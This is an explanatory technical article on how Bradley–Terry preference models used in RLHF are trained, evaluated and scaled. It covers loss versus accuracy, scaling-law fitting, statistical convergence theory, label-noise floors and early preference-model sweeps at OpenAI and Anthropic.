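# How Bradley–Terry preference models scale with model size and data

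## How a preference model is trained and how its scaling is measured

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. This number, called a score, estimates how good a response is for a given prompt. Developers train the model on comparisons. For each prompt, they collect two responses and record which one a person preferred, though the judge can also be another AI system or an automatic checker. Training a preference model is one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure for turning text predictors into conversational assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits that procedure with the success of ChatGPT's release.

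Language models improve so predictably with size and training text that developers use small training runs to plan large ones. Preference models start as language models but then learn from comparisons, which are scarcer and noisier than ordinary text, so they may not improve as predictably. If they do, a developer whose preference model is too weak can estimate beforehand how much it would improve from buying more comparisons or starting with a larger language model.

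### From one comparison to a loss

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, and a language model writes two responses. Response 1 recommends a fixed waking time and no caffeine after lunch, and response 2 recommends a glass of wine. An annotator prefers response 1. The training set entry for this comparison contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the annotator's reasons or the strength of the preference.

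The number of comparisons is a crude measure of data quantity because how much a model learns from each one depends on how developers choose the pairs. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse distinctions, such as format or when to refuse. If the two responses are very close, the labels become noisy and expensive.

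An ordinary language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a long vector of numbers at each token, and converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model, engineers usually replace that conversion with a small linear layer, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final token's vector. They run the model once on the prompt with response 1 and once with response 2. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1.

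The Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a prediction about the annotator. In Lambert's presentation each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. The score is the logarithm of the strength. For scores s₁ and s₂:

P(response 1 preferred) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

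With scores of 2 and 1 the strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73.

Training needs a measure of how wrong that prediction was. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

The annotator chose response 1, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would have been −log 0.27 = 1.31. A model that gives both responses the same score assigns each a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.693 whichever response the annotator chooses, the same as for pure guessing. The training program averages the loss over a batch of comparisons and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that average. According to Lambert, most practitioners go through the data only once because further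 passes tend to overfit.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair of responses and 73 choose response 1. Raising response 1's score relative to response 2's lowers the loss on those 73 labels and raises it on the other 27. The two effects balance when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1, where the model's probability matches the proportion of annotators who chose response 1. The average loss at that gap is 0.58, which is the minimum, so even a preference model that predicted these proportions perfectly would have a loss above zero.

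### What the comparisons leave open

Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probability of 0.73 and the same loss. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Zhao states the general result that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for an answer about sleep and a score of 3 for an answer about tax law therefore do not show that the first answer is better, and a score of zero has no particular meaning.

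Rescaling the scores changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability that the first response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88, so the comparisons constrain how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be. This constraint depends on the assumption that people's choices can be described by giving each response a single score and applying the logistic function to the difference. Zhao treats this assumption as a convenient approximation, and it fails in known ways.

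### What the scores are for

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve, and the preference model scores its responses. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To compute it, take the responses that the new policy writes, and average the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write them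 than the reference was. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The whole objective is

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of movement. Zhao proves that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy would give our two answers equally often, and these were the only two possible, then β = 1 shifts the balance to 73:27, β = 0.5 to 88:12, and β = 0.1 leaves the wine answer about one chance in 22,000. A constant added to both scores cancels in the rescaling, so the arbitrary level of the scores does no harm here. Real policies have far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this solution, and training algorithms only approximate it.

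Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Zhao credits to Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate preference model. Its derivation reads the same solution backwards. If a policy is optimal for some score, then that score equals β times the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

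loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen response − log-ratio of rejected response])

where a log-ratio is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response over the reference's. Training on this loss changes the policy directly, and the policy doubles as an implicit preference model. DPO still rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Another variant, the generative reward model, keeps the language model's text output instead of using a scalar output layer. It takes the prompt and the responses and generates a verdict in words, with or without reasoning first. Computing a Bradley–Terry loss then requires extracting a probability from a verdict such as "the first response is better".

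### Loss and accuracy are different measurements

Researchers test a preference model on comparisons held out of training. They report either the average loss on those comparisons or the pairwise accuracy, which is the share in which the preferred response got the higher score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap, so one measure can improve when the other does not.

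A difference in loss between a small and a large preference model can come from calibration alone, meaning how well each model's probabilities match how often it is right. A model that ranks 75 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, always with a gap of 1 between the scores, has an average loss of 0.56. Multiplying all its scores by four leaves the ranking and the 75% accuracy unchanged but makes the model badly calibrated. The loss on each of the 25 mistakes is then about 4, and the average loss rises to 1.02, which is much worse than guessing.

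The loss can also fall while accuracy stays the same. Zhao describes a classifier whose probability for the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy stays at zero because the wrong answer is still more probable. In the Bradley–Terry setting, the loss would have fallen from 4.61 to 0.80. A further rise from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by another 0.2 and takes the accuracy from 0% to 100%. Real test sets contain easy and hard pairs, so accuracy moves more gradually than this, but it is still a coarser measure than the loss.

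Which measure matters more depends on how the preference model is used. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them, through e^(score/β), although a uniform error in scale is harmless if the developer tunes β to compensate. Loss has an advantage for studying scaling because researchers can fit a standard formula to it.

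### The scaling law

A scaling law for loss has the form

L(X) = E + A·X^(−α)

In the scaling law L(X) = E + A·X^(−α), L(X) is the loss on held-out data and X is the resource that the experimenter varies, either the number of model parameters or the number of training comparisons. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large X becomes. For a preference model, it comes from disagreement and error in the labels. The other term, A·X^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its scale and depends on the units of X. The exponent α determines how fast the reducible loss shrinks, since each doubling of X multiplies it by 2^(−α). Plotting L(X) − E against X with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with slope −α.

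The formula comes from work on ordinary language models, where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a version without a floor in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that made such laws popular. For large models trained on a limited dataset, they found L(D) proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens, over more than two orders of magnitude. Doubling the data therefore cut the loss by about 6% (2^(−0.095) ≈ 0.94), and ten times the data cut it by about 20%. Halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times as much data by this formula. The exponent for parameters was −0.076, so doubling them cut the loss by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves but noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

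Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in and let both resources vary at once:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (This β is an exponent and has no connection with the KL penalty.) They read E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would defeat even a perfect model. Their fit gave E = 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.28, three times the 2020 figure. The two exponents describe different things. With a floor in the formula, 0.28 means that a doubling of the data removes 18% of the part of the loss that data can remove. Without one, 0.095 means that a doubling removes 6% of everything. The experiments differed in other ways as well, but the floor matters by itself: if a curve has a floor and someone fits it without one, the exponent they find near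 a loss of L is α(1 − E/L), which shrinks as the loss nears the floor. For a preference model with a loss of 0.60 and a hypothetical floor of 0.50, a true exponent of 0.28 would look like 0.05.

If the model size is fixed and only the amount of data grows, the two-variable form predicts that the loss will flatten at E + A/N^α, where the second term depends on model size, not label noise. Under a later fit to the same language-modelling data, the loss of a one-billion-parameter model would level off at 2.17, above the floor of 1.82. So a plateau as comparisons are added may mean that no model could learn more from the labels, or only that this model is too small.

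The floor is the hardest part to estimate, and Zhao warns that an error in it distorts the exponent. The history of the 2022 fit supports this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values even less accurate. An appendix to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit, to 217 of the smaller runs.

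| Fit | Floor E | Data exponent | Share of the data term that a doubling removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.37 | 22% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.46 | 27% |

A higher estimate of the loss floor comes with a higher estimate of the exponent, because the power-law term then covers less of the loss and has to fall faster to fit the same points. Both gaps arose despite hundreds of training runs. Mistakes caused part of the first gap. The second reflects a different selection of runs and a different fitting procedure, neither of which is obviously wrong.

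Preference models have a narrower range of loss for measuring scaling than language models do. Guessing at even odds gives a loss of 0.693, so the usable range lies between that number and a floor that is unknown in advance. The effect of model size is also harder to isolate than it was in 2020. A larger preference model starts from a larger language model, and if that language model was also trained on more text, a sweep over size varies the earlier training as well.

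### Telling a power law from a logarithm

Many studies report accuracy and not loss, and plot it against the logarithm of model size or data. If the points lie on a straight line, each doubling adds a fixed number of percentage points:

accuracy = a + b·log X

A linear trend in log X is a different claim from a power law, but the two are hard to distinguish over a narrow range of X. A power law X^(−α) equals e^(−α·log X), which is close to 1 − α·log X when α·log X is small, and that is a straight line in log X. Language models typically have small scaling exponents, so the approximation stays good over a wide range of X.

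In a hypothetical example, a preference model's accuracy starts at 60% and approaches a ceiling of 80% as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent 0.1. A logarithmic trend line passes through its accuracy at the starting amount of data and at ten times that amount.

| Comparisons, relative to the start | Power law | Logarithmic trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3.2 | 62.2% | 62.1% |
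| 10 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 100,000 | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Over the first tenfold increase in data, the curves differ by a tenth of a percentage point. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, the sampling error in an accuracy near 65% is about one point, so this difference is too small to detect. Even after a hundredfold increase, the difference is barely detectable. With 100,000 times the data, the logarithmic trend is above the ceiling. It would eventually pass 100%, so no logarithmic trend in accuracy can hold indefinitely, however well it fits the existing runs.

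A power law in the loss does not imply a power law in accuracy, because the relationship between them depends on the distribution of score gaps in the test set. A paper that shows accuracy rising linearly with the logarithm of model size or data has shown that scale helps over the range it tested, but determining whether the loss follows a power law requires measuring the loss itself.

The most direct remedy is to cover more orders of magnitude, as the table suggests. An independent estimate of the floor, E, also helps. If several annotators label the same pairs, their rate of disagreement gives a rough estimate of E without any curve fitting, which constrains the exponent much more tightly. The most demanding test is to fit the curve to the smaller runs, record its prediction for a larger one, then train the larger one and compare. Zhao recommends this over judging a law by the elegance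 of its formula, and also recommends checking the residuals, the errors left after the fit, for any pattern that would indicate a bend in the curve.

A scaling formula's close fit to existing runs is weak evidence that it will predict larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of language-model runs for every version of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the one found by the standard method. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run. The highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread came from the standard method stopping short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, where they could certify that two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit, the estimates still differed by a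 factor of 75.

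## What statistical theory predicts about more data

Statisticians have studied the Bradley–Terry model since 1952. Their results give a specific exponent for how error falls with more data in simple preference models, and upper bounds on the error of more complicated ones.

The Bradley–Terry model originally gave each item its own strength, estimated from the item's wins and losses. This works well for ranking chatbots, which can each appear in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, so that each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In a preference model's training data, each response usually appears in only one comparison. N responses then provide only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate strengths takes at least on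 the order of N log N. A preference model therefore has to compute its scores from features that many responses share, which also lets it score responses it has never seen.

### The classical rate

In the simplest case, the language model stays frozen and training adjusts only the linear layer, which has one weight for each of d features. The difference between two responses' scores is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features, so minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is ordinary logistic regression. The weights with the lowest training loss are the maximum-likelihood estimate.

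Call the expected loss on new comparisons, minus the loss of the best possible weights, the excess loss. Suppose also that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of weights reproduces the true preference probabilities. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) review the classical result in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. As the number of comparisons n grows with d fixed, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is d, so on average

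excess loss ≈ d / (2n)

In theory, excess loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. This is a scaling-law exponent of 1, far larger than the 0.28 to 0.46 that researchers have fitted to language models. With 4,096 features, the excess loss would be about 0.02 after 100,000 comparisons and 0.002 after a million.

With 10,000 comparisons the formula gives 0.20, but it doesn't apply there because n is too close to d. When comparisons are this scarce, some set of weights may rank every training pair correctly. Scaling up those weights then pushes the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1 and always lowers the training loss, so no finite estimate exists. For features with a Gaussian distribution, Chardon and colleagues prove that an estimate exists with high probability only once n exceeds a constant times B·d, where B measures how predictable the preferences are and equals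 the length of the true weight vector (or e, about 2.7, if that is larger). Beyond this threshold the excess loss is already of order d/n. More predictable preferences raise the threshold because less noisy labels make it easier for some set of weights to rank every training pair correctly.

Probably no weighted sum of frozen features reproduces human preferences exactly. Chardon and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions on the features, excess loss still falls at a rate close to d/n, but this excess is measured against the best weighted sum, not the true preferences. Such a preference model could therefore improve quickly with data and still level off at a loss well above the minimum set by label noise.

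### Why flexible networks learn more slowly

A neural network can represent scores that no weighted sum of the features can, but it has more parameters to estimate. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess loss by the sum of an approximation error and a stochastic error. The approximation error is the gap between the true score and the closest function the network can represent. The stochastic error comes from having a finite sample. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the stochastic error, so driving both to zero requires a network that grows with the data. In effect, the d in d/n keeps rising, so the excess loss falls more slowly than 1/n.

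How quickly the error falls depends on the number of input dimensions, d, and the smoothness of the true score, k, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Luo and colleagues prove that the squared error in the scores falls at least as fast as n^(−k/(d+2k)), apart from logarithmic factors. With k = 2 and 10 dimensions, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. With the same k and 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.0005, and doubling the data lowers the bound by 0.03%. If we know only that a function is smooth, estimating it at a point requires nearby examples, and the number of separate neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the dimension.

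They also simulated the trade-off, using 10 inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They measured regret, which is the true score lost by choosing the response that the model scores highest. As the networks grew from 64 parameters to about 20 million, regret fell, stayed roughly flat over a wide range of sizes, and then rose. Those networks learned everything from the comparisons, whereas a preference model starts from a trained language model, so the rise is weak evidence about large preference models.

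### The convergence theorem for neural Bradley–Terry models

Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss itself, for a network that maps a fixed embedding to a score. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a prompt and response, such as the final token's vector. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The embedding is known and has d dimensions, and the true score is a function of it with smoothness k.
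- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Near-certain preferences are rare. The probability that a random pair gives either response a chance below t of winning is at most a constant times t^a, for some a between 0 and 1.
- The network uses ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), with weights no larger than 1 in size and most of them equal to zero. Its depth, width and number of non-zero weights stay within limits that depend on n.
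- Training ends close to the lowest loss that the network could reach on the data.

For large enough n, the excess loss is then at most a constant times

L · log²(n) · n^(−(1+a)k / ((1+a)k + d))

where L is the network's depth. The theorem caps the penalty for any single prediction, since one extremely confident mistake could otherwise make the average infinite. The bound goes to zero as n grows, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. So do the differences between scores, over most of the embedding space.

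For k = 2, d = 10 and a = 1, the exponent is 0.29, twice the one Luo and colleagues obtain for the same smoothness and dimension. The gap comes from their proof, which uses a cruder bound on the stochastic error that shrinks only as 1/√n. It doesn't come from the data, because they assume bounded scores, which rule out near-certain preferences and so permit a = 1. Each result guarantees only a minimum rate at which the error falls, so neither exponent predicts the actual rate. The value 0.29 is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for language models only because of the chosen k and d.

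With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, even the better exponent is only 0.001, too small for any experiment to detect. If a preference model improves visibly with more comparisons, the score it is learning must be much simpler than an arbitrary smooth function of the whole embedding. This may be because the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) suggest in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

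A model can predict preference probabilities accurately and still have inaccurate scores. A small error in a probability p becomes an error in the score gap about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large, so an error of one percentage point changes the gap by about 0.05 at p = 0.73 and by about 1 at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses whose scores are fairly close.

Luo and colleagues favour clear preferences instead. They measure clarity with a number m between 0 and 1, which is higher when the best response rarely has a close competitor, and show that the exponent of their regret bound is proportional to 1/(3 − 2m). Going from no guarantee of clarity to almost perfect clarity triples the exponent. In their simulations, regret rose as they turned more of the pairs into near coin-flips. The two recommendations suit different uses. Best-of-n sampling needs only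 the right order, and a wide gap between responses leaves more room for error. Reinforcement learning also needs the size of the gap, which is hard to estimate when annotators all choose the same response.

### How a converging estimate can produce a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues study a policy that always chooses the response with the highest estimated score, where scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They first show that the squared error in the estimated score gaps, averaged over the pairs in the training data, is at most of order d/n. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Because the average gives little weight to pairs that are rare in the data, the error on those pairs can still be large. They construct an example with four responses in which the policy chooses a response whose score is overestimated for this reason.

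| Response | Features | True score | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 against A, one against C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one, against B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The true weights are −1 and 0.1, and D is the best response. Only the single comparison of B with C carries information about the first weight. The annotator picks B with probability 0.27, and the estimated first weight is then positive. A's estimated score then exceeds D's by that weight, so the policy chooses A, or possibly B, and loses at least 1 point of true score. The average loss of true score exceeds 0.1 however large n becomes, because the extra comparisons all concern A and B. The loss on held-out comparisons would not reveal this problem, because only about one in n of them would involve C, and the excess loss would therefore shrink in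 proportion to 1/n, as the classical theory predicts.

A pessimistic policy avoids the mistake by ranking responses by their estimated score minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty on A and B never shrinks, because both scores depend on a weight that only one comparison tests. D's score depends only on the second weight, the gap between A and B, which n − 1 comparisons test. D's penalty therefore shrinks as n grows, and with enough comparisons the policy chooses D, although no annotator ever saw it.

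The general guarantee requires the comparisons to be informative about the features of the responses that the best policy would choose, though they may cover other responses poorly. The pessimistic policy then falls short of the best one by at most a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by a coefficient that is large when coverage is poor. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore only halves this bound, although it cuts the excess loss to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a later theoretical paper, contains a similar bound that also depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

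Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a substitute because it keeps the policy near the responses the comparisons cover.

### The noise floor

More comparisons can remove only the excess loss. To find what remains, take one pair, and let p be the probability that a random annotator prefers response 1 and q the probability that the model predicts. The expected loss on a new label is

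−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p inside the logarithms splits this into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the entropy of the label and does not depend on the model. The other part is the KL divergence between the annotators' probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. Zhu and colleagues use this identity to show that the true scores minimise the expected loss even when the score is a nonlinear function of the parameters.

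If every label matches the better response with probability 0.73, then H is 0.58, the same minimum loss found earlier for annotators who split 73 to 27. No model that sees only the prompt and the responses can have a lower expected loss, regardless of its size or how many comparisons it was trained on. Its accuracy against these labels also cannot exceed 73%.

A single agreement figure for a whole dataset gives only an upper limit on the loss floor. Entropy is a concave function, so for a given average match the floor is highest when all pairs are equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 96% of labels matching the better response, and the other half are coin-flips. The average match is 73%, and the floor is the average of 0.17 and 0.69, which is 0.43. The floor would be higher if every pair had a 73% match.

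It is also easy to confuse how often an annotator chooses the better response with how often two annotators agree. Two annotators who each choose the better response with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If 73% is instead the measured agreement between annotators, each chooses the better response about 84% of the time, and the log-loss floor is 0.44 nats for equally hard pairs.

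Suppose that the floor is 0.58, and that a preference model trained on 10,000 comparisons has an excess loss of 0.10, which halves with each 16-fold increase in data (a power law with exponent 1/4). The table's last column gives the probability the model would assign at each excess loss if its only fault were underconfidence. The correct probability is 0.73 in every row.

| Comparisons | Excess loss | Total loss | Exponent since the previous row, if one ignores the floor | Predicted probability |
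|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.680 | – | 0.51 |
| 160,000 | 0.050 | 0.630 | 0.028 | 0.58 |
| 2.56 million | 0.025 | 0.605 | 0.015 | 0.62 |
| 41 million | 0.0125 | 0.5925 | 0.008 | 0.66 |

The model still has much to learn even where a plot of total loss looks flat. After 2.56 million comparisons, it predicts a probability of 62% where the true probability is 73%, and its score gaps are about half as wide as they should be.

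Three exact losses at equally spaced points on the logarithmic axis determine the floor, and losses of 0.68, 0.63 and 0.605 give 0.58. Real losses, however, contain sampling error. If the last loss were 0.610, the same calculation would give a floor of 0.60 and an exponent of 0.33. If it were 0.600, the floor would be 0.555 and the exponent 0.18. With 2,000 held-out comparisons, the sampling error of one average loss is about 0.01, though part of it cancels when every model is evaluated on the same test set. An independent estimate of the floor avoids this problem, but only if it accounts for how label noise varies between pairs.

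### What the theory leaves out

These results assume that comparisons are independent, but in real datasets they often are not. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses produced 36 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that training on such pairs still converges, but n in their bound is the number of rankings, not pairs. A scaling plot that measures data in pairs can therefore overstate how much data the model had.

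Annotators' tastes also make comparisons dependent. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that an annotator judges each response by its true score plus a personal bias, and that the difference between the two biases is drawn independently for each comparison. But someone who likes long answers brings the same bias to thousands of comparisons. More labels from that person reduce uncertainty about their taste but reveal little about anyone else's.

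The guarantees on the loss also assume that the test comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons. If the test set contains new kinds of prompts, or responses from a policy that has changed during training, the errors may be concentrated where the training data were thin, as they were for response C. The floor can also change, because people disagree more about some kinds of prompts than others. A floor and exponent estimated on one test set may not apply to another.

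The theory's largest omission is the training of the language model itself. Zhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both hold the features fixed, while developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons. For scores that are nonlinear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues could prove only an error bound with a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they left removing that term as an open problem. The later theorems give bounds that do shrink to zero, by measuring error in the scores or probabilities instead of the parameters, but they also assume fixed inputs.

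This also leaves the effect of model size undetermined. A larger language model usually produces longer vectors, so by the formula d/(2n), a preference model built on them should need more comparisons. But the true score may also be closer to a weighted sum of the larger model's features, which would lower the level at which the loss flattens. The formula accounts for the number of features but not for this possible reduction in loss, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether the larger model is better for a given number of comparisons.

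## Early sweeps on human-labelled comparisons

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained preference models of several sizes on comparisons that people had labelled for the purpose. These sweeps are the main historical evidence on how quickly real preference models improve with data and what a larger language model adds, two questions the theory leaves open.

### Accuracy gained per doubling

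In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers read a post and chose the better of two summaries, producing 64,832 comparisons. The researchers started each preference model from a language model they had already fine-tuned to write such summaries, then trained it on the comparisons in a single pass, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

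The sweep covered seven preference models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised pairwise accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Much of that gap arises because the sweep varied model size by a factor of 80 but data by only a factor of 8.

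Larger size also helped on summaries of news articles, even though the preference models had not been trained on any news. The model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time. That is a gain of 1.7 percentage points per doubling of model size, almost the same as on Reddit posts, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

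A model can be more accurate on average and still have a persistent bias. When a labeller's edit improved a summary and shortened it, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also observed that this model, trained on all the data, was approaching the accuracy of a single human. A single human's accuracy is still some way below the highest possible. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, so a perfect preference model would match about 83% of the labels if all pairs were equally hard.

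### Ranking compared with imitation

A developer could also ignore the rejected responses and train a language model to imitate the chosen ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic studied when a preference model does better than that. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the last. All seven were pretrained on 400 billion tokens of text, so the larger models had not seen more text than the smaller ones.

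Both methods used the same pairs. The preference model learned to score responses using the Bradley–Terry loss. The imitation model learned to predict the text of the better response, and ranked two new responses by the average log-probability it assigned to their tokens.

Askell and colleagues divided their nine datasets into two groups. They called six of them binary because each answer is either right or wrong. To build one of these, they took about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had language models write new versions, and paired versions that passed with versions that failed. The other five were a passage-completion test and four sets of moral judgments.

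The remaining three datasets were ranked, meaning that answers are better or worse by degrees. One was OpenAI's summarisation data, which Askell and colleagues split into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a described event. In the third dataset, it is to judge which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

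On all three ranked datasets, the preference models were much more accurate than the imitation models, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On the binary datasets, the two methods performed about equally well at every size.

Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples available for imitation. If both summaries of a post are poor but one leaves out slightly less, imitating the better one still teaches the model to write a poor summary. Keeping only the best summaries avoids this but throws away most of the data. A preference model can use the poor pair because it learns which differences make a summary better, and those differences still matter when both summaries are good. Code that passes its tests is already a good target for imitation, so the failing version adds less.

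The strength of the imitation models may also help explain the result. Anthropic's code models had already been trained on a great deal of Python. Askell and colleagues mention a study from the same year that had only thousands of mathematical problems for training. In that study, a model trained to recognise correct solutions gained more from additional data than imitation did, even though correctness is binary. Binary discrimination may therefore add little only where imitation is already strong.

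The division between binary and ranked datasets is also imprecise. Passing a test is binary, but code quality is a matter of degree, as acknowledged in the paper. Only one of the three ranked datasets, the summarisation data, consists of human choices between responses to a prompt, so the finding that preference models scale better than imitation on such comparisons rests mostly on that dataset.

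### Preference pretraining

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues added an earlier stage of training, which they called preference model pretraining. After learning to predict ordinary text, the model trains on millions of comparisons taken from public websites, and then on the small dataset of interest.

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
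| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Answer with the higher score, based on votes and on acceptance by the questioner | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Comment with more upvotes | Another comment on the same post | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | Passage after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | The vandalised passage | 1.4 million |

They tested the effect by fine-tuning on only 500 or 5,000 pairs and averaging accuracy over seven tasks: the three ranked ones and the four sets of moral judgments. With 500 pairs, preference pretraining on the mixture of all three sources clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Preference pretraining helped even when the websites had little in common with the final task, as when models pretrained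 on Stack Exchange answers were fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts.

Preference pretraining worked only when the model also kept learning to predict the text of the better response. Without that second objective, it helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than one with no preference pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only to rank learns shallow cues, such as length, that do not carry over to other tasks.

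They also found it better to discard the fine ranking that votes provide. If answer A had beaten answer B, they replaced that comparison with two others:

- "good: A" beats "bad: A"
- "bad: B" beats "good: B"

The model then learns to sort answers into good and bad instead of placing them on a scale. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

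The result surprised some of the researchers, since the models were going to be used for ranking. They reasoned that a model that has learned a detailed ranking from votes must unlearn it wherever the new task ranks things differently. They tested this with an artificial task in which models learned an arbitrary order of 676 symbols, some after first training on shuffled versions of it. The more shuffled the version, the more examples the models later needed to learn the correct order, and the most shuffled versions were worse than no preference pretraining. Training first on a split into a top half and a bottom half was about as useful as training on a moderately shuffled order.

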